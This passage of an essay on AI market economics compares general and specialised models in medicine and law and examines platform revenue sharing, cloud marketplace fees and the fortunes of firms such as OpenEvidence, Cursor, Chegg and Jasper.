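*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Nature Medicine published a revised version in June 2026. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the revised版 study tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against the two clinical products on 500 questions from two standard medical benchmarks, and a panel of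 three AI models marked the answers. Peer reviewers objected that the general models might have seen the benchmark answers in training, so the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from doctors. Three of a group of 12 doctors rated each answer to these questions without knowing which system had produced it. The general models scored higher than the clinical products on all three sets of questions.

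Later the same month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. The study used 620 questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence, and 149 doctors compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialities. The table gives each system's *win difference*, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

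| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources. Many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, for example, doctors preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy in 45% of comparisons and GPT-5.5's in 15%, and saw no difference in the other 40%. Length explains some of GPT-5.5's poor result, because doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.

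Both studies have conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence accused Vishwanath's group of asking for access to its system to build a competing product, while the group says it disclosed its interests properly. In Feng's study, OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors, and only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it emailed finished. However, OpenEvidence also led on questions from OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark, where its advantage in accuracy fell to 14 points.

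The source of the questions may account for much of the disagreement. Vishwanath's group took its real queries from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, and Feng's group took its from OpenEvidence, so each kind of system did better on questions from its own users. Doctors may already use the two kinds for different questions. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a foundation model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If many doctors do the same, general models can grow in medicine without driving out specialist ones.

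These comparisons also cover whole products, including their search tools and sources. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) isolates the effect of medical training by testing medical models against the general models they were made from. On questions about appraising scientific articles, only one pair differed significantly. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* likewise found that few medical models outperformed general ones, but notes that the models also differed in age and size.

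*LiveMedBench* (2026), which tested 38 models on medical cases, shows why model size matters when comparing general and medical models. GPT-5.2, a general model, scored 39.2%, well above every medical model. The paper still argues that medical models do more with fewer parameters. Its evidence is that MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Google's open Gemma model, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model. This evidence is weak, since Qwen3-14B, a general model with about half of MedGemma's parameters, scored 15.4%.

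The case for MedGemma is stronger in medical images. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma beat much larger general models on visual tasks, and its smallest version cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. Specialising also preserved most of the base model's general ability, since MedGemma scored only slightly lower than Gemma models of the same size on general tests.

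In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, an even smaller model, with 0.1 billion parameters, sorted patients' requests to an online hospital more accurately than both a general model 70 times its size and a larger medical model. The comparison was uneven because only the small model had trained on the hospital's data. That training also explains the result, since the hospital had its own rules for routing requests, which couldn't be worked out from medical knowledge. A general model trained on the same data might have done as well, but it would have cost more to run.

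The results are closer in law. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT, three legal products and a group of lawyers on 200 questions about American law. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, as did the legal products on average. The legal products scored six points higher for citing valid sources, which counted for 40% of the total mark, so this added about 2.4 points to their overall score relative to ChatGPT's. All four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

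ChatGPT was more accurate than the legal products on five of the ten types of question, and it was the only participant whose scores did not fall when a question involved the laws of several places. The legal products' advantage came largely from access to legal databases, which a general-model company could license. The result may understate what specialist products can do, because the market leaders did not take part, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The tests date from July 2025, so both kinds of product have had time to improve.

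### A market in which the generalist did not take over

Tests like these compare finished products, whereas *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies general and specialised agents competing in an artificial market. Agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, so an agent earns money by leaving the work in a state that others will pay to continue. The final agent collects the reward for a correct result. All agents pay rent, those that run out of money disappear, and rich ones produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

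One of the tasks was to answer financial questions from company filings. Each specialist could use only one of four tools, such as web search or a search of official filings. Qi and colleagues then added an agent with all four tools to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly after about 11 tasks but then shrank back to a single agent, while the two most successful kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's instructions had become long and vague as it tried to cover everything, while the specialists' had become more precise.

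The experiment was very small. The agents trained on 30 tasks and took a 20-question test. The market scored 60% and a single agent with every tool scored 45%, a difference of three questions. In mathematics, the market's best run beat the single agent by 57.0% to 51.9%, but the market averaged only 43.9%.

The specialists were also copies of one general model with different written instructions, and the model never changed. Nobody paid to train them, so economies of scope could not affect which agents survived. The result suggests that dividing a job among narrow agents can work better than giving one agent every tool. That would influence how a company arranges its agents, but the company could still buy all of them from the same general-model developer.

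### Products that developers drop

Developers sometimes abandon a popular use, so a larger market does not always pull them toward breadth. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, the video app it had launched less than six months earlier. At the time, its managers were telling staff to put programming and business customers ahead of side projects. Making video takes a great deal of computing, and OpenAI could use the same chips for work that businesses pay more for. OpenAI faced a real version of the choice between bookkeeping and better programming, and it chose the more profitable work over a wider range of uses.

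The decision narrowed OpenAI's products more than its research, since the company said the Sora team would keep working on simulating the physical world for robots. Labs have also been expanding into new kinds of work. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's partnership with the software company Benchling for biology, and OpenAI's partnerships with Shopify and Stripe for shopping. So revenue pressure has made OpenAI drop a costly medium while it and its rivals move into more professions.

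### General base, chosen specialities

This evidence suggests that AI investment buys depth in profitable specialities on top of a general base. The base gives a model some ability in almost everything. Further spending makes it reliable in selected kinds of work and, through transfer, improves some other kinds, mostly those that pretraining already covered well.

Such a bundle could still become very broad. In the loop-gain examples, a seller captures 3% of the value of the work it opens up and reinvests half of that. If a new speciality costs $20 million, the reinvested money covers this within a year when the work is worth about $1.3 billion a year. The million bookkeepers in the earlier example earn $50 billion between them, far above that threshold, and so do workers in many other occupations. If making the system reliable costs a hundred times as much, the threshold rises to $133 billion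 a year, which excludes bookkeeping. How general the market makes AI therefore depends heavily on the cost of turning a system that can make a plausible attempt at a job into one that does it well enough for customers to pay.

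## How general models gain from the products built on them

The developer of a general model can sell access to it and let other companies pay to make it reliable at each job. The firm behind the contract tool, for example, hires lawyers to check results, connects the tool to clients' files and finds buyers. It also pays the model's developer whenever the tool uses the model, so if the tool succeeds, the developer earns fees from legal work without entering the legal market. The firm bears most of the loss if the tool fails. A product that other companies build on like this is a *platform*.

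A platform changes both the developer's cost and its revenue in the loop-gain formula. In the earlier example, a point of task coverage cost $9 billion and earned the developer $9 billion, half of which it reinvested, so the gain was 0.5. Suppose outside firms take over most of the work, so that the developer spends $1.5 billion per point and earns $3 billion. If it still reinvests half, the gain doubles to 1 even though revenue has fallen by two-thirds, because cost has fallen even more.

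This broadens the range of products faster than the model. The contract firm's instructions, test cases and client connections stay in its own product, so the model becomes more general only if the developer spends the fees on making it so.

### Where a customer's dollar goes

Many companies buy Claude through a *cloud marketplace*, where Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells software to its data-centre customers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), marketplaces accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Total revenue was $16.3 billion, so about $7.8 billion came through marketplaces.

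The cloud providers keep part of this money. In 2025 they took about $351 million on $2.16 billion of sales, or 16 cents per dollar, according to a Reuters calculation relayed by 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Their cut seems to have grown since. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its fees to channel partners, the firms that help sell its models, rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If all of that went to the cloud providers, they kept about 35 cents per dollar, but the true figure may be lower because Anthropic has other channel partners.

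How Amazon's cut is calculated could explain the increase. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* (2026) relays a report that Amazon has received roughly half of the gross profit on Claude sales through its cloud, which is what remains after the cost of running the model. If that cost falls from 68 cents per dollar of sales to 30 cents, Amazon's cut rises from 16 cents to 35. Under such terms, Anthropic keeps only half of what it saves by making its models cheaper to run.

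The table traces one dollar that a lawyer pays for the contract tool, assuming the tool's maker spends 30 cents of it on Claude through a marketplace.

| Part of the dollar | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by the contract firm for its other costs and profit | 70 cents | Assumed |
| Kept by the cloud as a sales fee | 5 to 10 cents | 16% (2025) to about 35% (high estimate for 2026) of 30 cents |
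| Left for Anthropic | 20 to 25 cents | Remainder |
| Spent by Anthropic on computing | 16.5 cents | 55% of revenue, its average for the first half of 2026 |
| Spent by Anthropic on computing for new models | about 8 cents | Assumes half of computing |

The 55% comes from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). If Anthropic rented all its computing from the cloud provider that made the sale, that provider could receive up to 27 of the 30 cents.

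Anthropic nevertheless records the full 30 cents as revenue and the cloud's fee as a marketing expense, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, according to 龙. Anthropic replies that accounting rules require it, because Anthropic sets the price and delivers the service. Either way, Anthropic can't spend the fee on its next model.

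### How a generalist and a specialist share the work

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model this relationship mathematically. A *generalist* builds a technology, and a *domain specialist* adapts it to one field. They first agree on the generalist's share of revenue, δ. The generalist then invests until the technology reaches some level of performance, and the specialist decides whether to improve it further. Revenue rises in step with final performance, while each improvement costs more than the last. In the simplest version, where costs grow with the square of the improvement, the two players choose:

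generalist's performance = δ/(2c<sub>0</sub>)

specialist's improvement = (1 − δ)/(2c<sub>1</sub>)

Here c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> measure how expensive improvement is for the generalist and the specialist. Each invests more when its share of the revenue is larger.

Even a generalist that could set the terms may therefore leave the specialist some revenue. If improvement costs the specialist half as much as it costs the generalist (c<sub>1</sub> = c<sub>0</sub>/2), the generalist earns most by taking two-thirds of the revenue. The table applies the equations to a market of hypothetical size.

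| Generalist's share | Generalist spends | Specialist spends | Total revenue | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $75 million | $0 | $150 million | $75 million | $0 |
| Two-thirds | $33 million | $17 million | $200 million | $100 million | $50 million |

Sharing with one specialist makes the generalist richer but the general technology worse, because the generalist leaves some of the work to the specialist. Adding more fields reverses the decline in the technology. If a second identical field appears on the same terms, every improvement to the general technology earns money in both fields, so the generalist doubles the technology's performance and spends $133 million on it instead of $33 million.

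This platform version of the market-size argument depends on the strong assumption that an improvement to the general technology raises revenue equally in every field. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that transfer between kinds of task was much less even. The equations also represent performance as a single number, so they can't distinguish a technology that does harder work from one that does more kinds of work.

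Some fields get no product at all. Laufer and colleagues divide specialists into *contributors*, who improve the technology before selling it, *free-riders*, who sell it unchanged, and *abstainers*, who don't sell it. A specialist can profitably sell the technology unchanged if its share of the revenue exceeds its fixed costs. It will invest in improvements if the first bit of extra work adds more to its revenue than to its costs. If neither is true, it abstains.

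Suppose a specialist firm could bring in $10 million from a hospital scheduling tool, the model provider takes 40% of that, and regulatory approval costs $8 million. The firm would keep $6 million, which is less than the cost of approval. Unless further work on the tool pays for itself, hospitals get no product and the provider earns nothing from them. If the provider took only 10%, the firm would keep $9 million and could afford to enter the market. A provider that charges every field the same rate may therefore leave some fields unserved.

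A better general model could also solve the problem. If it raised the tool's revenue to $14 million, the specialist's 60% would be $8.4 million, enough to cover approval. The provider would gain a field without doing any hospital-specific work. Small fields with high fixed costs may have to wait for a better general model.

The model leaves out much of what worries real application firms. It assumes that there is only one generalist and that the players keep to the split they agreed before investing. In practice, AI companies usually charge by the token instead of taking a share of revenue, and they can raise or lower their prices or launch a competing product after a customer has built its own.

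### How concentrated the market becomes

Application firms get worse terms if only one model is available. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most advanced models tend toward *natural monopoly*, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Training is expensive but serving one more customer costs little, so the average cost falls as sales grow. A second company that trains a similar model largely duplicates the first one's spending. They expected fierce competition among less advanced models, which more companies can afford to build.

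So far the frontier has a few large sellers instead of one. OpenAI led the market when Vipra and Korinek wrote, and Anthropic passed it in revenue three years later. That is compatible with their argument, since they expected early leaders to stay ahead only if they kept investing heavily. But having several sellers also lets an application firm use one provider's offer to negotiate with another.

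Their main worry was that a dominant provider would extend its power into the markets of the firms that build on it. They also saw an obstacle, which is that the provider may lack data those firms hold. A hospital already has records of its patients' treatment, while OpenAI would have to acquire such data to offer healthcare itself. Amazon, by contrast, collected sales data from the merchants on its shopping site and could use it to compete with them, as critics accused it of doing. A model provider sees how much each customer uses its model but may never receive the customer's most valuable data.

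### When the provider becomes a competitor

Anthropic could collect the whole dollar instead of 20 to 25 cents if it sold the contract tool itself, but it would also have to pay for the legal experts, integration and sales staff that the other 70 cents now cover. Entering a market is therefore most attractive where many customers want nearly the same product, because the provider can spread those costs over many sales. In Bresnahan and Gambardella's terms, providers should enter the deep markets and leave the many small ones to outside firms.

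Programming fits this prediction. Anthropic sells Claude to companies that make coding tools, such as Cursor, and competes with them through Claude Code, which it launched publicly in mid-2025. Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months, according to Futurum Group. Anthropic needed little outside data or expertise, because its own engineers are the kind of customer the product serves.

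Anthropic then moved toward other professions. It announced Cowork, an agent for office work, on 12 January 2026, according to a briefing in The Information's *Microsoft Moves to Respond to New Threats From Anthropic*. Later that month it released plug-ins that adapt Cowork to legal, financial and sales work. In early February, shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which all sell information and software to lawyers, each fell more than 10% in a day.

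The fall is evidence of what investors feared, not of lost sales. The three companies own large legal databases, while the plug-ins consisted mostly of instructions and connections to other software. By Vipra and Korinek's reasoning, such companies should be among the harder ones to replace. Cancelled subscriptions would be better evidence than share prices, but they would take time to appear because businesses often subscribe for a year or more at a time.

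The threat of entry can harm the platform even if the provider never enters the market. A firm that expects Anthropic to copy a successful product has less reason to spend $20 million developing one. In Laufer and colleagues' model, this would act like a smaller revenue share: some contributors would invest less and others would abstain. The provider would then have to pay for more of the specialised work itself.

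### Switching and open models

Application firms can also leave, because most large customers have no long-term contract. Two unnamed customers reportedly each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. A firm that changes models has to retest its product and rewrite some of its instructions, but it doesn't have to rebuild everything.

The contract firm can also switch for only part of its work. Suppose it sends the easiest 80% of its requests to an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run, at a tenth of Claude's price. Its spending on models falls from 30 cents per dollar of sales to 8.4 cents, of which only 6 cents go to Claude. Anthropic would keep the customer but lose 80% of the revenue.

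Open models limit what a provider can charge even when nobody switches. If Claude makes the contract tool worth $100 a year more to each lawyer than an open model would, Anthropic can charge at most $100 more than the open model costs, however valuable the legal work is. Laufer and colleagues leave this limit out of their equations because they assume a specialist who rejects the deal earns nothing. With a good open model available, the specialist can reject the deal and still sell a product.

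Like falling prices, this competition pushes the provider to improve its model but not necessarily to broaden it. Breadth has one advantage here, since a firm with ten products may prefer to test and approve one model for all of them. But that convenience may not justify paying ten times as much for routine requests.

### Clouds that are also investors, suppliers and rivals

Amazon and Google sell Claude, rent computers to Anthropic, own shares in it and develop competing models. Zinner notes that they and Microsoft also buy Claude for their own use or products. These roles give them mixed incentives. Amazon gains when Claude sells well through any channel, because it holds a stake in Anthropic that Fortune (2026) put at roughly $74 billion on paper, based on Anthropic's February valuation. Google also gains from Claude's sales, but it keeps more of each sale when a customer chooses Gemini.

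龙 reports that Anthropic acknowledged the conflict in its draft prospectus, which warned that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could influence how much computing they give it and how hard they promote its models. Amazon and Google also collect payments from many of Anthropic's customers. At the end of 2025 they were due to collect 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, so a dispute with either could delay cash that Anthropic needs.

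The cloud providers have limited formal control over Anthropic. Most holders of its non-voting shares are what Anthropic calls "strategic business partners", and the investment agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though either company can waive its own cap. The supply contracts give the providers more leverage. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion over about seven to ten years. Zinner reports that Anthropic can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them.

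The feedback loop requires investment to depend on earlier commercial results, and the financing agreements also contain direct evidence that some of it does. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more through 2030. The additional money depends partly on whether Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months meets set targets, and Google can defer funding tied to those targets. Amazon's offer of up to $15 billion depends instead on milestones for computing capacity. If Anthropic's sales fell short, it could also lose access to Google's money, while its minimum payments to Google stayed the same.

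## Specialised AI that makes money

Some companies with narrow AI products are growing fast, and a few make large profits. How their success bears on the market-size argument depends on whose model they use. A company whose industry-specific application runs on Claude or GPT pays for every request, so its success adds to the demand for general models. A company that trains its own specialised model keeps that money, and its profits are evidence that narrow development can pay for itself.

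Many companies now both rent general models and build their own specialised ones. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, rents general models and sends each task to the cheapest one that can do it well. *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has also released its own legal model, Tenet. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, has its own family of models called Composer. Both companies started from versions of Kimi, an open-weight general model whose developer, Moonshot AI, paid for the broad training.

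### What the accounts show

Public companies publish audited accounts, but startups usually announce a *run-rate*, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 or the yearly value of current subscriptions. When a company is growing fast, its run-rate is higher than its revenue over the past year. OpenEvidence, the medical search company, had a run-rate of $50 million in June 2025, $150 million at the end of 2025 and $300 million in July 2026. Its actual revenue over the 12 months to July 2026 was probably less than $200 million.

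The table's figures for Meta, AppLovin, XTX Markets and Waymo come from annual accounts. OpenEvidence's come from PYMNTS's *Medical AI Startup OpenEvidence Weighs $200 Million Funding Round* (2026), which cites The Information, which quoted an unnamed source. Harvey's come from a post by its co-founder Winston Weinberg, cited in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026). Cognition's revenue figure comes from *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (Riley, 2026), and The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* covers its heavy spending. Cursor's revenue figure comes from The Decoder, and the newsletter Newcomer reported its negative gross margin.

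| Company and product | Who trains the model | Revenue | Profit or loss | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, advertising on its apps | Meta | $201 billion | $60 billion net profit | 2025, audited |
| AppLovin, advertising in mobile apps | AppLovin | $5.5 billion | $3.3 billion net profit | 2025, audited |
| XTX Markets, automated trading | XTX | About £2.7 billion | About £1.3 billion net profit | 2024, audited |
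| Waymo, driverless taxis | Waymo | $1.5 billion, including Alphabet's other small ventures | $7.5 billion operating loss, on the same basis | 2025, audited |
| ElevenLabs, synthetic voices | ElevenLabs | $330 million run-rate | Not published | End of 2025, company claim |
| OpenEvidence, medical search | OpenEvidence, at least in part | $300 million run-rate | Break-even on cash flow | July 2026, unnamed source |
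| Harvey, legal work | Outside developers, and Harvey on an open base | Over $400 million run-rate | Not published | September 2026, company claim |
| Cognition, programming agent | Outside developers and Cognition | Nearly $900 million | Spending far more cash than it earns | September 2026, press reports |
| Cursor, code editor | Outside developers, and Cursor on an open base | $3 billion run-rate | Negative gross margin in 2025; nothing published since | April 2026, press reports |

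Specialised AI is clearly profitable in advertising and trading, where it chooses adverts or forecasts prices. The companies in medicine, law and programming do work that customers could also give to Claude or ChatGPT, and none of them has published a profit. Harvey may still be profitable, since private companies don't have to publish their earnings. But it has raised more than $1.5 billion, and its latest investors valued it at about 39 times its yearly revenue, which reflects expected growth more than current earnings.

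### Markets that can fund their own model

When someone opens Instagram, Meta's advertising system estimates how likely that person is to click on each advert or buy the product. It combines the estimate with the advertiser's bid and picks the adverts likely to be worth the most. Slightly better estimates earn Meta slightly more per advert, and it shows billions of adverts a day. Meta told investors that in the second quarter of 2025 a new advertising model raised *conversions*, the purchases and other actions that advertisers want, by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook.

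Meta sold about $196 billion of advertising in 2025. If improving the model raised that by 1%, Meta would earn nearly $2 billion more a year, about a hundred times the $20 million it cost to train for one new speciality in the earlier example. Meta has enough demand to pay for its own model, as Google did for its own chip.

A general language model could not easily do this work, because it lacks Meta's records of what people click on and is too slow and expensive to score thousands of adverts in a fraction of a second. The profit also depends on Meta's ownership of apps that more than three billion people use, from which it made large profits with much cruder models.

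AppLovin is a clearer example because it has become narrower. It used to make mobile games as well as placing adverts in other companies' games. In 2025 it sold its games business and kept the advertising system, which earned about 61 cents of net profit per dollar of revenue that year. AppLovin is now looking for more advertisers outside gaming, which would give it more customers for the same prediction task without making its AI much more general.

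XTX Markets forecasts the prices of shares, currencies and other assets, and trades on the forecasts with its own money. Unlike ordinary software companies, it is protected by the fact that a forecast is worth less once other traders have it, so a general-model developer couldn't sell the same advantage to every trading firm. XTX has no reason to sell its model either. It uses trading profits to pay for its own computing facilities, including a data centre in Finland that costs more than €1 billion.

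Narrow AI can also pay for general AI. Meta spends part of its advertising profit on general models that compete with OpenAI's. Its 2025 net profit was about three times the $19.2 billion (Fortune, 2026) that OpenAI spent on research and development that year. A company can therefore fund years of work on a general system from one narrow market. This makes generality more likely, but it isn't the feedback loop, because the money doesn't come from selling a more general system.

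### Private content and a large audience

OpenEvidence gives doctors free access to its search engine and makes money by selling advertising to drug companies. More than 757,000 clinicians use it regularly, according to MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026). Its market is therefore the drug industry's advertising budget, which is not part of the software budgets or wages that AI companies use to estimate their markets.

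On the available estimates, OpenEvidence appears to earn far more from each consultation than it spends serving it. Sacra's *OpenEvidence* puts use at about 20 million consultations a month in January 2026, when the annual revenue run-rate was around $150 million. That is $12.5 million a month, or about 62 cents a consultation. At the reported gross margin of 90%, each consultation cost about 6 cents to serve. If the margin held at the July run-rate, OpenEvidence could spend about $270 million a year on training models, paying staff and selling advertising before making a loss.

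This is a feedback loop inside one profession. Advertising sales to drug companies pay for a better medical product, which attracts more doctors and therefore more advertising. But the evidence is thin. The break-even claim comes from one person involved in talks about new funding, and the margin comes from a private company's reported figures.

OpenEvidence's main protection is probably its content and audience. Sacra's *OpenEvidence vs Doximity* describes its exclusive access to leading medical journals such as JAMA. Drug companies pay $70 to $150 or more per thousand advert views because the viewers are doctors looking up treatments. OpenAI launched a rival, ChatGPT for Clinicians, in April 2026, and OpenEvidence was still growing in July, though three months is a short test. In a press release that month, OpenEvidence (2026) cited a Stanford-Harvard study as finding that doctors choose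 it over all other AI chatbots combined. Doctors can leave a free product as quickly as they adopt it, however, and a journal can sell its content to someone else when an exclusive contract ends.

### Approval, liability and equipment

A hospital usually reviews an AI tool before its doctors may use it with patients' records. Doximity, a professional network for American doctors, sees tighter hospital rules on AI as an advantage (Landi, 2026, *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*). The number of health systems that have bought its AI products rose from 165 to more than 190 in a quarter. A company that has passed the review can sell to the whole hospital, while doctors may have to stop using tools that haven't passed. But a developer of general models can get the same protection if it is willing to wait for approval.

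Liability has a similar effect in law. A lawyer who files a document with an invented citation is responsible for it, whichever AI system wrote it. Law firms therefore have good reason to pay for sources they can check, controls on who sees a client's files, and records of what the system did. Harvey's 3,000 customers pay about $133,000 a year on average. Its revenue roughly doubled between March and September 2026 while its number of customers more than doubled, so it has grown by signing up customers rather than by charging each one more.

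Driverless taxis have the strongest barriers to entry. Waymo needs permits, vehicles, sensors, depots and staff who can recover a stranded car, and it has to answer for crashes, so a chatbot company can't enter the market with a software update. But meeting these requirements is expensive, and the segment of Alphabet's accounts that includes Waymo lost about $5 for every dollar of revenue in 2025. About $2.1 billion of that loss was a charge for Waymo employees' pay. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, so investors expect it to become profitable eventually, but it is not yet an example of specialised AI that pays for itself. It also relies partly on more general AI, because it built its driving simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates many kinds of interactive worlds.

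Midjourney, which trains its own image models, is a smaller and older example. Its founder, David Holz, said in August 2022 that it was already profitable, and it had taken no money from outside investors. It has never published accounts. His claim suggests that a small company could once support itself with a narrow model, but the large chatbots now include image generation in an ordinary subscription.

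### How Cursor grew, and why it sold

Cursor shows how hard it is for a company to stay independent when its product relies mostly on a general model. Four MIT students founded its maker, Anysphere, in 2022 and launched Cursor in March 2023 as an improved version of Microsoft's open-source code editor. A programmer could describe a change in ordinary English, and a rented model would write the code. Annualised revenue passed $1 billion in 2025, reached $2 billion in February 2026 and was $3 billion by the end of April.

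For much of that time, customers apparently paid Cursor less than it cost to serve them. Newcomer reported negative gross margins that varied from week to week, because some customers used far more AI than others. In June 2025 Cursor changed its $20 monthly plan to include $20 of AI use at the model developers' list prices. According to Simplify, that was enough for about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4. This works out at about 9 cents a request, so a customer who made 500 requests in a month would have cost Cursor about $44 at those prices. Some customers used up their allowance after a few prompts and faced unexpected charges. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, apologised and offered refunds.

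Anthropic, Cursor's main supplier, was also becoming its main rival. An employee cited by 鲍 in *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* said Cursor accounted for 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue in the early days. Anthropic executives reportedly assured Cursor's managers that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major commercial product. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualised revenue was about $500 million higher than Cursor's. A $200-a-month Claude Code subscription could use up to $5,000 of computing, The Decoder reports, and Cursor could not match that while it paid Anthropic for the same models.

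In January 2026 Truell called an urgent staff meeting and said Cursor had to build its own models. A team of about 20 researchers took open general models and used reinforcement learning to train them further on Cursor's data. Cursor says it did more than 85% of the work behind Composer 2.5, which came out in May and uses Kimi as its base. An earlier version, Composer 1.5, had already become the second most popular model on the platform, and running it cost Cursor much less than paying to use Anthropic's large models.

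Training frontier-level models takes more computing than Cursor could easily pay for. In April the company gave SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. If SpaceX declined, it would owe Cursor $10 billion plus another $10 billion in computing. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, paying entirely in shares (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*).

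Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the end date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. According to Simplify's summary of a Wired report, Cursor had been one of OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of the year, and OpenAI expected more than $1 billion in annualised revenue from it. *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition* (Hart, 2026) reports Truell as saying that OpenAI's models accounted for only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic. Both figures could be right if Cursor had since moved most of its requests elsewhere, or if the requests it sent to OpenAI were unusually expensive.

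By then Cursor also offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Musk said recent versions of Grok had improved significantly after training on a large amount of Cursor data. So Cursor first helped pay for Claude and then supplied training data for Grok, another general model. Outsiders can no longer tell whether Cursor makes money. SpaceX's AI revenue was $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists Cursor as one of several contributors, along with computing leases and Grok.

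### What general models did to Chegg and Jasper

Chegg charged students a monthly fee for homework answers, many of them written by human experts. In May 2023 its chief executive told investors that ChatGPT was reducing the number of new customers, and Chegg's shares lost almost half their value in a day. Chegg had already announced a product that used GPT-4, but students could ask ChatGPT directly. Later, AI summaries at the top of Google's search results answered questions that used to bring students to Chegg's website. Revenue fell from $767 million in 2022 to $618 million in 2024, and in the third quarter of 2025 it was 43% lower than a year earlier. Chegg then announced it would cut 45% of its staff.

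Chegg's private data consisted of millions of solved problems. That data stopped protecting the company once a general model could solve a problem about as well without having seen Chegg's answer. OpenEvidence is in a better position because doctors often need to know what a particular trial found, which a model has to get from the published article because it can't work it out by reasoning.

Jasper wrote marketing copy with GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Investors valued Jasper at $1.5 billion in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone ask for the same copy for free. Jasper laid off staff in July 2023, and The Information reported that September that the company had cut its revenue forecast for the year by at least 30%. Jasper now focuses on marketing departments in large companies, which want the copy to follow their style and approval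 rules.

Jasper and Cursor both had a supplier that became a competitor. Jasper's customers mostly wanted text, which they could get from ChatGPT and paste wherever they liked. Programmers worked in Cursor's editor all day, and it recorded which suggestions they accepted. Those records were useful training data, and because sales kept growing, Cursor had time to build a model.

### How businesses divide their spending

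The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025: $18 billion on infrastructure, including $12.5 billion for access to foundation models, and $19 billion on applications, which it divided into three groups. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic and in AI application companies, so it benefits if readers believe that both markets are large.

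| Kind of application | Example | Spending in 2025 | Share of application spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, for staff in any job | ChatGPT Enterprise | $8.4 billion | 44% |
| Departmental, for one function in any industry | Programming tools | $7.3 billion | 38% |
| Vertical, for one industry | Medical note-taking | $3.5 billion | 18% |

If only vertical products count as specialised, they received less than half as much as horizontal ones. But programming tools, which made up $4 billion of departmental spending, also serve a single occupation. If all departmental products are included, the specialised share of application spending was 56%. Vertical spending had also grown quickly from $1.2 billion in 2024, and nearly half of it came from healthcare.

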